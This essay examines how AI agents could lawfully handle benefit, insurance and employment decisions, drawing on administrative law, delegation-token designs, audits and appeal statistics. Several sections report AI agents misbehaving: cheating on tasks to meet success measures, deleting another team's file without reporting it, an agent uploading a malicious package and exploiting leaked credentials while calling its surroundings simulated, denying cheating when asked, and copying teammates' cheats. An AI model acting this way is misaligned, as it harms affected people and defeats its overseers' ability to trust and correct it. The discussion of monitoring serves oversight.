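In the 1980s Westminster City Council sold council homes in marginal wards because its leaders expected homeowners to vote Conservative. The council had the power to sell homes, but in *Porter v Magill* (2001) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it could not use that power to win elections.

The nearest equivalent in an agent is a proxy goal, something easy to measure that stands in for what the office wants. Suppose the office judges its agent by how many claims it closes each week. The agent gives Mrs Ahmed two days to send a pension document, gets no reply and refuses her claim. It had the power to ask for documents, set deadlines and refuse claims, but it used those powers to raise the number of claims it closed.

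AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

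Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

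An office could not take its own error rate from this table, because none of these scenarios is a heating grant claim. But the models differ enough to matter when choosing a supplier. If the same rates applied to 400,000 claims, the best model would cheat on 3,200 of them and the worst on about 251,000.

Security tests earlier in the year gave a narrower range. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted a model as cheating if it left the scope of a task or did something the rules expressly prohibited. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the five models it tested, all older than GPT-6.2 Astra, tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of tests. The institute treats these figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The models did not always admit cheating when researchers asked, so an office can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated.

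### Explaining away the evidence

Somerset County Council banned deer hunting on its land in 1993. Many councillors had simply thought hunting was wrong. The Court of Appeal found the ban unlawful because the councillors had not considered whether it would benefit the area, which was the test in the statute.

If an agent fails to open a relevant document, the failure will usually show up in a log. An agent that reads the document and explains it away is harder to deal with. In the most serious of Anthropic's four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security firm's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

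Anthropic tested this explanation by changing the evidence and re-running the model. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task.

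A benefits office doesn't ask its agent to attack anything, and these models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. But an agent under pressure to close files might read an ambiguous letter from a pension provider in the same selective way. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80%. The 30% is hard to interpret because the models took these actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

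The case also shows a weakness in supervision. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A supervisor in the heating grant office should therefore look at what the agent did to a claim before reading the agent's account of it.

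### Following a policy too closely

In *British Oxygen* (1971), the government could give firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. It refused British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a public body may have a policy as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

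An agent with a fixed rule against waiving recent debts would not consider Mr Novak's reasons, and tighter controls can make this worse. Suppose the office, worried about fraud, blocks the agent from waiving more than £200. Mr Novak owes £300, so the agent can only refuse him, whatever is in his letter. The office has turned a policy into a rule without exceptions. It could avoid this by also blocking the agent from refusing, so that his request goes to a caseworker.

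### Giving an agent its own keys

If an AI agent logs in with a caseworker's password, the tax authority cannot tell which of them looked up a person's record. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents separate identities. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's flight bookings without their airline password.

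Their scheme uses three digital credentials, called tokens. One identifies the official, and another identifies the agent and can describe its limitations, such as being unable to process video. The third, a delegation token, links the agent to the official and sets out what the agent may do and until when. The official signs this token digitally, and it can include an address where other services can check whether she has withdrawn it. Before answering a search, the tax database can verify who sent the agent, whether the search is permitted and whether the permission has expired.

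South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce a limit on resources, such as "Read the tax records of this week's applicants", even if somebody tricks the agent. A limit on tasks, such as "Find out whether applicants qualify", is much harder to turn into a list of permitted operations. Instructions in ordinary language can express it, but South and colleagues consider them too ambiguous to rely on alone. They suggest having a language model turn the official's instructions into exact rules for her to correct and approve. She could overlook a mistake, but she would be checking one set of rules instead of thousands of searches.

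The agent could also be required to ask for approval before doing anything that is hard to undo, such as sending a refusal or deducting money from a pension. If it asks too often, people start approving requests without reading them. South and colleagues would use fixed rules to settle routine requests and save human approval for rare or sensitive ones. But refusals are both sensitive and common, so the office could not make approval requests rare without letting the agent refuse people by itself.

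A correct rule can lose its meaning when it is converted into permissions for software to enforce. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send email, so the mail service checks the permission correctly and still lets the agent write to Bob. In the heating grant office, "post decision letters to the claimant's registered address" could become "post letters" in the same way.

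Zhou and Zhang express the requirement formally. If *P* is the set of actions the office approved and *E* is the set its controls allow in practice, *E* must be a subset of *P*. A control that is too strict blocks some approved actions and wastes the agent's time, while one that is too loose lets the agent do something nobody approved, even though each check works as designed.

A public body already keeps a record of which officials may use the minister's powers. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking agents against the same record that an organisation uses for its human delegates. If the heating grant office did this and the minister took the power to waive debts away from a grade of officials, an agent acting for them would lose it at the same moment, without anyone having to remember to change its prompt.

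### Agents that pass work to other agents

The law presumes that a delegate may not pass on a power without permission, but agents often divide a job among other agents. The heating grant agent might send difficult pension questions to a specialist agent from another supplier. A statute like Australia's Migration Act, which covers computer programs under the minister's control, might not extend to an agent that the office never chose.

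Several new designs would at least make the chain visible. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats users and agents as distinct kinds of delegate and traces every agent back to the user who started the chain. *AIP* (2026) describes tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on. An agent that may read 1,000 files could give the pension specialist access to Mrs Ahmed's file alone, and the specialist could not give anyone more than that. But no standard format exists for recording such chains. According to *AI Identity* (2026), industry guidance and a project at the US standards institute NIST both treat this gap as an obstacle to organisations adopting agents.

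Agents can together exceed a mandate even if each keeps to its own limit. Suppose an agent may waive up to £10,000 of debts a week and divides the work between two others, each with a £10,000 limit. Together they could waive £20,000. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the overall limit before it acts. Checking the balance and reserving the money must happen in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the same last £300.

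No token stops agents from copying one another's bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

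The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the others did. If these results hold for casework, an office that finds its agents closing claims improperly should remove those files from any record that other agents can read, because marking them as mistakes would not be enough.

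### Taking the power back

An official can withdraw an agent's permissions in seconds, much faster than they could suspend a caseworker. But the effect depends on what the agent has already done. According to Zhou and Zhang, withdrawing access prevents future searches but does not delete information the agent has already copied, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. A payment order may go through even after the agent that sent it has lost its authority.

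Suppose an official stops the heating grant agent while it is waiting for the bank to confirm a £300 payment to Mrs Ahmed. The agent can't try again, but the official doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. If she assumes it failed and pays the grant herself, Mrs Ahmed may get £600 and later be told to repay half. The office needs a record of the agent's unfinished actions and has to check each one with the bank.

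Other agents in the chain may keep working after the first one stops. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent source of authority remains. That makes sense for a pension specialist that serves three offices, provided it stops using the heating grant office's files.

Legally, revoking a delegate's power doesn't usually undo what the delegate did with it. If an AI agent lawfully refused 900 people before its power was revoked, those refusals stand until an official or a court changes them.

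### Whether permissions bind more tightly than orders to staff

A supporter of agents can reply that offices have more control over agents than they have ever had over people. A caseworker who must not look up her neighbour's income can often do so anyway, and the office may find out only later or never. With an agent, the office can set permissions that make the search impossible.

Experiments support part of this reply. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks, each with three different prompts, and audited all 1,518 attempts. The strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing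 the test's infrastructure.

By comparison, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple changes to the agents' environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not make the agents less successful. The two studies used different tasks, so the percentages do not prove that technical restrictions work better than instructions, but restrictions don't depend on the agent's co-operation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. An office that tests its agent only on simple claims may therefore underestimate how often it cheats.

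The reply is much weaker for powers the agent needs to do its job. Permissions control what an agent can access or change, but most grounds of unlawfulness also depend on how or why it acts.

| Legal limit | How the heating grant agent could break it | What a permission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside the power | It looks up a claimant's daughter | Block the search |
| Improper purpose | It refuses claims to raise its count of closed files | Little, if it has the power to refuse |
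| Ignoring relevant matters | It explains away a pension provider's letter | Make it open the letter, but not weigh it fairly |
| Rigid policy | It refuses every waiver on a recent debt | Block refusals, so that a caseworker decides |
| Passing the job on | It gives files to another agent | Block the handover, or narrow the access that goes with it |

An office can avoid part of this problem by withholding whole powers from the agent. For example, if the agent has no power to refuse claims, it cannot refuse one for a bad reason. But caseworkers must then make those decisions themselves, which reduces the work the office bought the agent to save.

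### Making an agent answer to the law

Legal scholars have looked for ways to control how an agent uses the powers it keeps. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* starts with the usual problems of having someone act on your behalf: they know more than you do, they have discretion and they may not be loyal. Employers respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts these will work well on AI agents that are hard to interpret and act at great speed and scale. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible to others and settle who is liable for them.

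In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be designed to refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. The law would give agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. The proposal could restore a safeguard that public bodies lose when they replace staff who might have objected to an unlawful order.

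Having an agent refuse unlawful instructions works best for clear violations, such as an order to reject everyone with a foreign surname. On a disputed point, such as whether a pension lump sum counts as income, an agent that overruled the office would be taking a power nobody gave it. It could more safely stop and report the conflict to an official. The Mythos 5 case also suggests that a model that interprets evidence in favour of finishing its task may interpret the law that way too.

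*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes building an agent's legal authority into the software around it. The paper accepts that an organisation's own controls can set what an agent can access, but argues that current technical standards cannot establish who is legally responsible for the agent, which law it acted under or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each agent and tie it to at least one identified legal person. A digital legal document would set out the agent's authority, and software would check each act against that document and the law in force at the time.

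For the heating grant office, this could catch mistakes that ordinary permissions miss. If Parliament repealed the power to recover old grants on 1 April, the system could block a demand on 2 April even though the agent's login still worked. Mrs Ahmed could also use the register to find out who was responsible for the agent. But the system depends on correctly written legal documents, and a government that misread its own statute, as in Robodebt, could write the mistake into them. Blycha and colleagues list drafting as one of the limits of their design, and say it still needs a formal threat model and testing in practice.

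Their design also has to deal with clauses that a program can't check exactly. A program can easily check a date or a spending limit, but a clause against refusing people in order to meet a target requires a judgement about why the agent refused Mrs Ahmed. Re-running her file several times without the target in the prompt could provide some evidence. If the agent then refused her much less often, the target was probably influencing the decision, even though every search and letter had been within the agent's permissions.

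## The requirements applied to one agent in a benefits office

An AI agent can stay within its permissions and still wrongly end a disabled person's benefit. Suppose a British office pays £100 a week to people who cannot walk 50 metres on most days. Its agent reads claims, requests medical evidence, makes decisions, writes to claimants, starts payments, and recovers money.

Ms Reid, a claimant, has multiple sclerosis. She writes on her renewal form that she can reach the corner shop on a good day. The agent asks her doctor for a letter, but the letter doesn't say how far she can walk. The agent treats what she can do on a good day as what she can do on most days, and concludes that she can walk 50 metres and has been able to for 20 weeks. It ends her benefit, tells her she owes £2,000 and starts taking £80 a month from her other benefits.

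This agent does more than governments currently say they want AI to do. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, is testing a model that picks claims for review but says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The US veterans' department has also said that AI will not replace its human claims processors, and some of its staff have reportedly received incorrect information from the tools they already use, according to Robles's *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026).

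The four views ask for different things at almost every step of Ms Reid's case.

| Requirement | Agent as the official's tool | Statute needed | Right to a human | Procedure and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The officer's own power | A law that covers this kind of system | A law, and a person to decide | A law that requires testing |
| Named official | The officer who uses the agent | Whoever the statute names | Someone who read her file | Someone who can stop the agent |
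| Notice | An ordinary decision letter | Whatever the statute requires | A warning that no person decided | Details of the system and its tests |
| Hearing | The agent may collect her account | Writing, if the statute allows it | A person who listens to her | Whichever method prevents most mistakes |
| Reasons | The agent's, if the officer adopts them | Reasons that match the statutory test | Reasons a person will defend | Reasons the office can check against a log |
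| Appeal | The existing route | The existing route, if the law recognises a decision | A human reviewer | A reviewer with different weaknesses |
| Similar cases | The officer's choice | The legislature's choice | A person to reconsider each one | A search for everyone affected |

### Who may decide, and who answers

The office needs a statutory power to end Ms Reid's benefit, whether a clerk or an agent does it. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 may be enough, because it lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, points out that Parliament passed this law long before language models were in common use. It also warns that a system without proper human oversight could still involve an unlawful delegation.

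The section's wording suits a program that runs on the ministry's own machines. If a supplier runs the model and can change it overnight, a court would have to decide whether any officer is really responsible for operating it. The section also allows the use of contractors' computers, but only for decisions the contractor could have made itself.

The duty to name an official needs to change. If the agent makes 100,000 decisions a month, an official who works 140 hours a month has about five seconds for each. That volume is realistic, because the cases listed in DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) add up to about 385,000 in three months for one disability benefit. The official can therefore answer only for how she supervises the agent, and she needs the power to stop it and to reopen decisions in bulk. Ms Reid also needs to be able to reach someone who can change her result, so her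 letter should name a caseworker with that power.

### Notice, a hearing and reasons

The requirement to give notice also applies to the agent, with some changes. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, Chaney (2026) proposes that public bodies tell everyone affected by an automated decision that they used automation and how they used it. Without such notice, Ms Reid might assume that someone had read her form and disbelieved her.

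Timing matters more than it did with clerks because an agent can end her benefit seconds after her doctor's letter arrives. The office should therefore send her the proposed decision first and give her, say, 28 days to reply. It should also tell her if the agent puts her claim on hold. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) gives the example of a system that wrongly marks an application as suspicious, which delays help while somebody reviews it. The applicant then has no decision to appeal against and may not know that anything has gone wrong.

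The agent can meet only part of the duty to give a hearing. It could do the written part well, perhaps better than a busy office. It could ask Ms Reid how many good days she has in a month, and her answer might settle the matter. But if the agent flags her answer as doubtful, someone has to decide whether to believe her, and an agent cannot be answerable for disbelieving her. An official should therefore talk to her before the office rejects her account. If officials nearly always believe claimants after talking to them, the office will also learn that its agent flags too many truthful answers.

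The requirement to give reasons also applies to the agent, with two changes. "You can walk 50 metres" is a reason, but it doesn't show her the mistake. The letter should quote the legal test, "on most days", beside the sentence from her form that the agent relied on, so that she can see they don't match. The office should also keep its log and the version of the system it used until any appeal is over, so that a tribunal can have the case re-run without the remark about the shop.

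### What appeals find and what an audit finds

Suppose 2% of the 100,000 decisions wrongly refuse or end a benefit. That is 2,000 people a month. If one in ten of them appeals and wins, the office learns of 200 mistakes and misses the other 1,800.

One in ten is a plausible appeal rate. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026) reports that people appealed against 11.5% of the 4.1 million refusals issued in 2024 by Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that provide public health cover in the United States, mostly to older people. In Britain, JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) found that only 46% of disability claimants whose award stayed the same after an internal review went on to appeal, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded.

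An official who counted only successful appeals would put the agent's rate of wrongful refusals at 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. A random audit gives a much better estimate. If auditors check 1,000 of the month's files, they should find about 20 wrongful refusals. The margin of error, for a share *p* in a sample of *n* files, is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.9 percentage points here. The office could be fairly confident that it wrongly refuses between 1,100 and 2,900 people a month. The range is wide, but even its low end is more than five times the number found through appeals. At 25 minutes per file, the audit would take three officials about a month.

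The audit is worse than appeals at finding rare mistakes. If the agent misunderstands an unusual illness that affects 100 claimants a month, the audit has a 37% chance of sampling none of them. If one in ten of those claimants appeals, the office will get about ten appeals that mention the same illness.

A sample of 1,000 is also too small to show reliably that the agent is getting worse. If the rate of wrongful refusals rises from 2% to 3%, another 1,000 people a month lose money they were owed, but the auditors will find about 30 mistakes instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 4,000 would halve the margin of error and usually reveal the change.

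People who prefer human decision-makers also have reason to want these audits. DWP reports that tribunals overturned 3% of its initial disability decisions over five years. That isn't an error rate, because some claimants won by bringing new evidence and other wronged claimants never reached a tribunal. An audit of officials' decisions would show whether the agent is better or worse than the people it replaces.

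### Why recovery should wait

The right of appeal still applies, but it should do more when an agent can raise a debt and start collecting it immediately. If Ms Reid's appeal takes ten months, the office will have taken £800 from her before the hearing. Repaying the money if she wins would not undo ten months of unpaid bills.

If the office waits and then wins, it can still collect the £2,000. At 4% interest, the delay costs about £67. The full cost is higher because some people will die or move away before they pay, and others will appeal only to gain time. The tribunal could deal with appeals made only to gain time by letting recovery resume in hopeless cases. Even with these added costs, the office can bear a delay more easily than Ms Reid can.

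The suspension has to apply to every system that can collect the debt. In *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*, Emilios Kyrou (2026), the president of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, describes a case where this did not happen. The Australian tax office automatically kept people's tax refunds to cover alleged overpayments of family benefits, without checking whether they had an approved repayment plan or a pause. Its notices did not explain how to challenge this. Both public bodies argued that keeping a refund was not a decision the tribunal could review.

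The case for continuing Ms Reid's £100 a week during the appeal is weaker, because ten months of payments would come to about £4,300, which the office might never recover if she lost. The office could make continued payment depend on need, as the US Supreme Court did in *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, but it should judge need by her income rather than by which benefit she receives.

One in ten people appeal, so suspending recovery only for them does not protect the rest. The office should wait at least a month before taking money from anyone, and use its audits to find debts that nobody has challenged.

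### A reviewer who does not share the mistake

Officials must generally send an appeal to somebody who took no part in the original decision. If the same model reviews the appeal, or a caseworker relies on that model's summary, the review may repeat the original mistake. The model could again read "on a good day" as "usually", or leave the phrase out of the summary.

Even two different models often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept the same false statement:

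*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people qualify for the benefit. The agent would wrongly refuse 10% of them, and a second model reviewing its decisions would wrongly refuse 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both models refuse 50 of these people. If the second model makes only mistakes that the agent also makes, both refuse 500. The second model is equally accurate in both cases, but it fails to correct ten times as many wrongful refusals when its mistakes overlap with the agent's.

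Buying the second model from another supplier may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, partly by probing their internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, the lower correlation would reduce the number refused by both models from about 285 to 220. But when the researchers counted shared mistakes directly, the difference was small. Both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in pairs from different families, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' accuracy varied so much that it mattered more than their family.

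Adding more models has a similar problem, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, so better models may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared mistakes even between two different kinds of AI judge. None of these studies used benefit claims, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

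The office can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. It could ask both models, in separate questions, whether Ms Reid can walk 50 metres on most days and whether she cannot. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false statement in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of the ten they contradict themselves by also accepting the true one. The other four mistakes are consistent, so this check can't distinguish them from correct answers.

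A human reviewer should therefore read Ms Reid's form and her doctor's letter without the agent's summary. The reviewer might misread them too, but is less likely to misread them in the same way as the agent. Over the past five years, 27% of DWP's internal reviews of this disability benefit changed the award. If a model reviewed its own decisions and that figure fell to 5%, managers might think the first decisions had improved, even if the model was only repeating its mistakes.

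### When the supplier updates the model

When an update changes results, the office should test the system again and give notice, as Caputo proposes, but it also has to decide what to do with claims already in progress. If the supplier replaces the model while 20,000 people are waiting for a decision, two people who applied on the same day with the same illness could get different results because the agent opened one file before the replacement and the other after it.

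The office could run both versions on all 20,000 files, with the outgoing mail disconnected. If the versions disagree on 400, officials can decide those in about 167 hours. Agreement on the other 19,600 means that the update made no difference to those people, but it does not prove that the results are right, since models from one developer tend to share mistakes.

The disagreements may also reveal mistakes in closed cases. If the new version's interpretation of "on a good day" is correct, the old one has probably refused many people like Ms Reid, and the office should look for them. If the new version just applies a stricter standard for medical evidence, it has introduced a policy that nobody approved, and the office should not use the new version until an official approves that policy.

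Ms Reid's own appeal should not depend on the update, because the legal test is still whether she can walk 50 metres on most days. The office should not treat running her file through the new version as a review.

### Correcting everyone else's case

If Ms Reid wins, the office should reopen the other decisions that rest on the same mistake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024) observes that public bodies often repeat errors instead of learning from appeals, which creates expensive work for tribunals. This requirement has to be stronger for an agent than it usually is for human officials, because an agent can repeat an error much faster. However, a good log also makes the affected cases easier to find.

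When the president of Australia's new tribunal formally notifies a public body of a systemic problem, that body has three months to tell an advisory council what it has done or will do about it. The president, Kyrou, had issued two such notices by July 2026, although the tribunal decides more than 65,000 cases a year. A member of the registry staff spotted the problem with tax refunds. Three months is also a long time for a fast system, because the agent in this example would make another 300,000 decisions in that period, including 6,000 wrongful refusals. If half of those refusals came from misreading "on a good day", 3,000 more people would lose money through a mistake the office already knew about.

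However, the tribunal can be wrong. Kyrou's first notice concerned a 2024 ruling on how to assign people's income to benefit periods. The Department of Social Services disagreed with the ruling and kept using its own interpretation while it waited for an appeal. In 2026 Australia's High Court decided that the department's interpretation was correct. If the law had required the department to reopen every case immediately, it would have had to reverse thousands of lawful decisions and then reinstate them.

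A duty to correct similar cases should therefore let the office appeal first, as long as it notifies everyone the ruling might affect and stops collecting their debts during the appeal. An agent makes both steps easy, so the office would have little excuse to skip them.

### Appeals that AI helped to write

All this depends on appeal bodies that already have too much work. Boughey writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies (*Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Complaints to the local government Ombudsman rose by 33% in a year (Ombudsman, 2026). DWP had 71,000 unfinished internal reviews for its main disability benefit in October 2026 and another 88,500 for Universal Credit (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

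It is harder to establish how much of this was caused by AI. People applied for judicial review 2,630 times in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 times in all of 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) treats this as a theory that still needs testing, and notes that AI would be expected to affect judicial review less than complaints systems that cost little or nothing to use.

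More appeals could help people like Ms Reid, since so many wrongly refused claimants currently give up. Suppose the agent refuses 40,000 people a month, 38,000 of them correctly. At present, one in ten of the 2,000 wrongly refused and one in 20 of the others appeal, which makes 2,100 appeals a month. If AI triples both rates, there will be 6,300 appeals a month, and the number of wrong refusals that go unappealed will fall from 1,800 to 1,400. But if the tribunal can decide only 2,500 appeals a month, it will have a backlog of 45,600 after a year, and a new appellant will wait about 18 months.

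The tribunal could use AI to sort and summarise appeals, but if it used a model like the office's, the tribunal might miss what the agent missed. Reducing the number of appeals would be safer. If auditors noticed the "good day" mistake in the first month, the office could correct it before most of the people affected had to appeal. The tribunal could also put similar appeals on hold while it decided one test case.

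### The same agent at an insurance company

Ms Reid also has a private policy that pays £900 a month if she is too ill to work. Her insurer uses the same agent, which refuses her claim for the same reason.

The insurer doesn't need a statute to let the agent decide, so the statutory view barely applies. The claimant generally cannot ask for judicial review or rely on the public-law duty to hear her. But the policy is a contract, and if it entitles her to payment, a court can order the insurer to pay, however the insurer reached its decision. Data protection law also applies. Because the agent uses her health information, the insurer would probably need her explicit consent to let it decide alone, and she could then ask for a human to intervene.

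Ms Reid might be better off in one respect dealing with an insurer than with a public body. In *Pintarich*, Australia's tax office avoided being bound by its own computer-generated letter. But in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If an insurer's agent sent Ms Reid a letter wrongly saying that her policy covered her, the insurer might find it similarly hard to disown the letter.

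The insurer also has less power to take money back. It can usually reduce her future payments, but it cannot deduct a debt from her state benefits. If she refuses to pay, it must sue her and prove what she owes.

But the insurer keeps the money when somebody with a good claim gives up. In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the refusals that people appealed in 2024, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High*. About 3.6 million other refusals were never appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but even if only one in ten of those refusals was wrong, there would be about 360,000 mistakes.

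Regulation can replace some of the duties that public law would have imposed. Since January 2026, US rules have required insurers to give specific reasons when they refuse to approve treatment in advance, and to publish how often they refuse and how often appeals succeed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* uses the resulting data to show that appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans that private companies manage, and 43% in plans that people buy on the public insurance marketplaces. The figures can show that a company often reverses its refusals, but they don't show which treatments it refused, so readers can't tell from them what its agent gets wrong.

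### The same agent at work

Ms Reid's employer might use the agent to manage sick leave. The agent would read doctors' notes, decide who gets sick pay, recover overpaid wages and recommend dismissals.

A private employer needs no statutory authority for this either, and most of its duties come from employment law. In Britain, an employer generally needs a fair reason and must follow a fair procedure to dismiss someone who has worked there long enough, and it must make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff. An employer that dismissed Ms Reid because its agent misunderstood her illness could lose on both grounds. In much of the United States, a private employer can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as it doesn't discriminate or break another specific law. California's SB 947 will add a human check from July 2027.

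The software company may share responsibility. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a seller of AI screening software had acted on behalf of the employers using it. If that approach prevails, a supplier could not avoid discrimination law merely because its customers made the final decision.

Workers face the same delays as benefit claimants, and those who have lost their wages may not be able to wait. Claims to Britain's employment tribunals rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims reached 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Howell's *Generative AI Spam Clogs the Paths to Justice* (2026) reports a similar rise at Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair dismissal, pay disputes and discrimination. The Commission estimates that its workload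 has grown by 70% in three years. It partly blames AI, and says the surge is making it harder to resolve disputes on time.

This makes it more important for an employer to suspend recovery voluntarily, because British law generally lets it take overpaid wages out of the next pay packet. It could promise to deduct nothing until a manager who has not seen the agent's summary has heard from the worker. The employer and the insurer could also tell people when an agent has made a decision, audit a random sample of decisions every month, and reopen similar cases when they find a common mistake.

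A company might hesitate to do this, since an audit that finds 20 mistakes in 1,000 files could become evidence against it in court. An insurer would also have to pay claims that it could otherwise have ignored. Companies that are serious about these promises could put them in the insurance policy or the employment contract so that Ms Reid could enforce them, since she probably couldn't enforce a statement of principles on a website.
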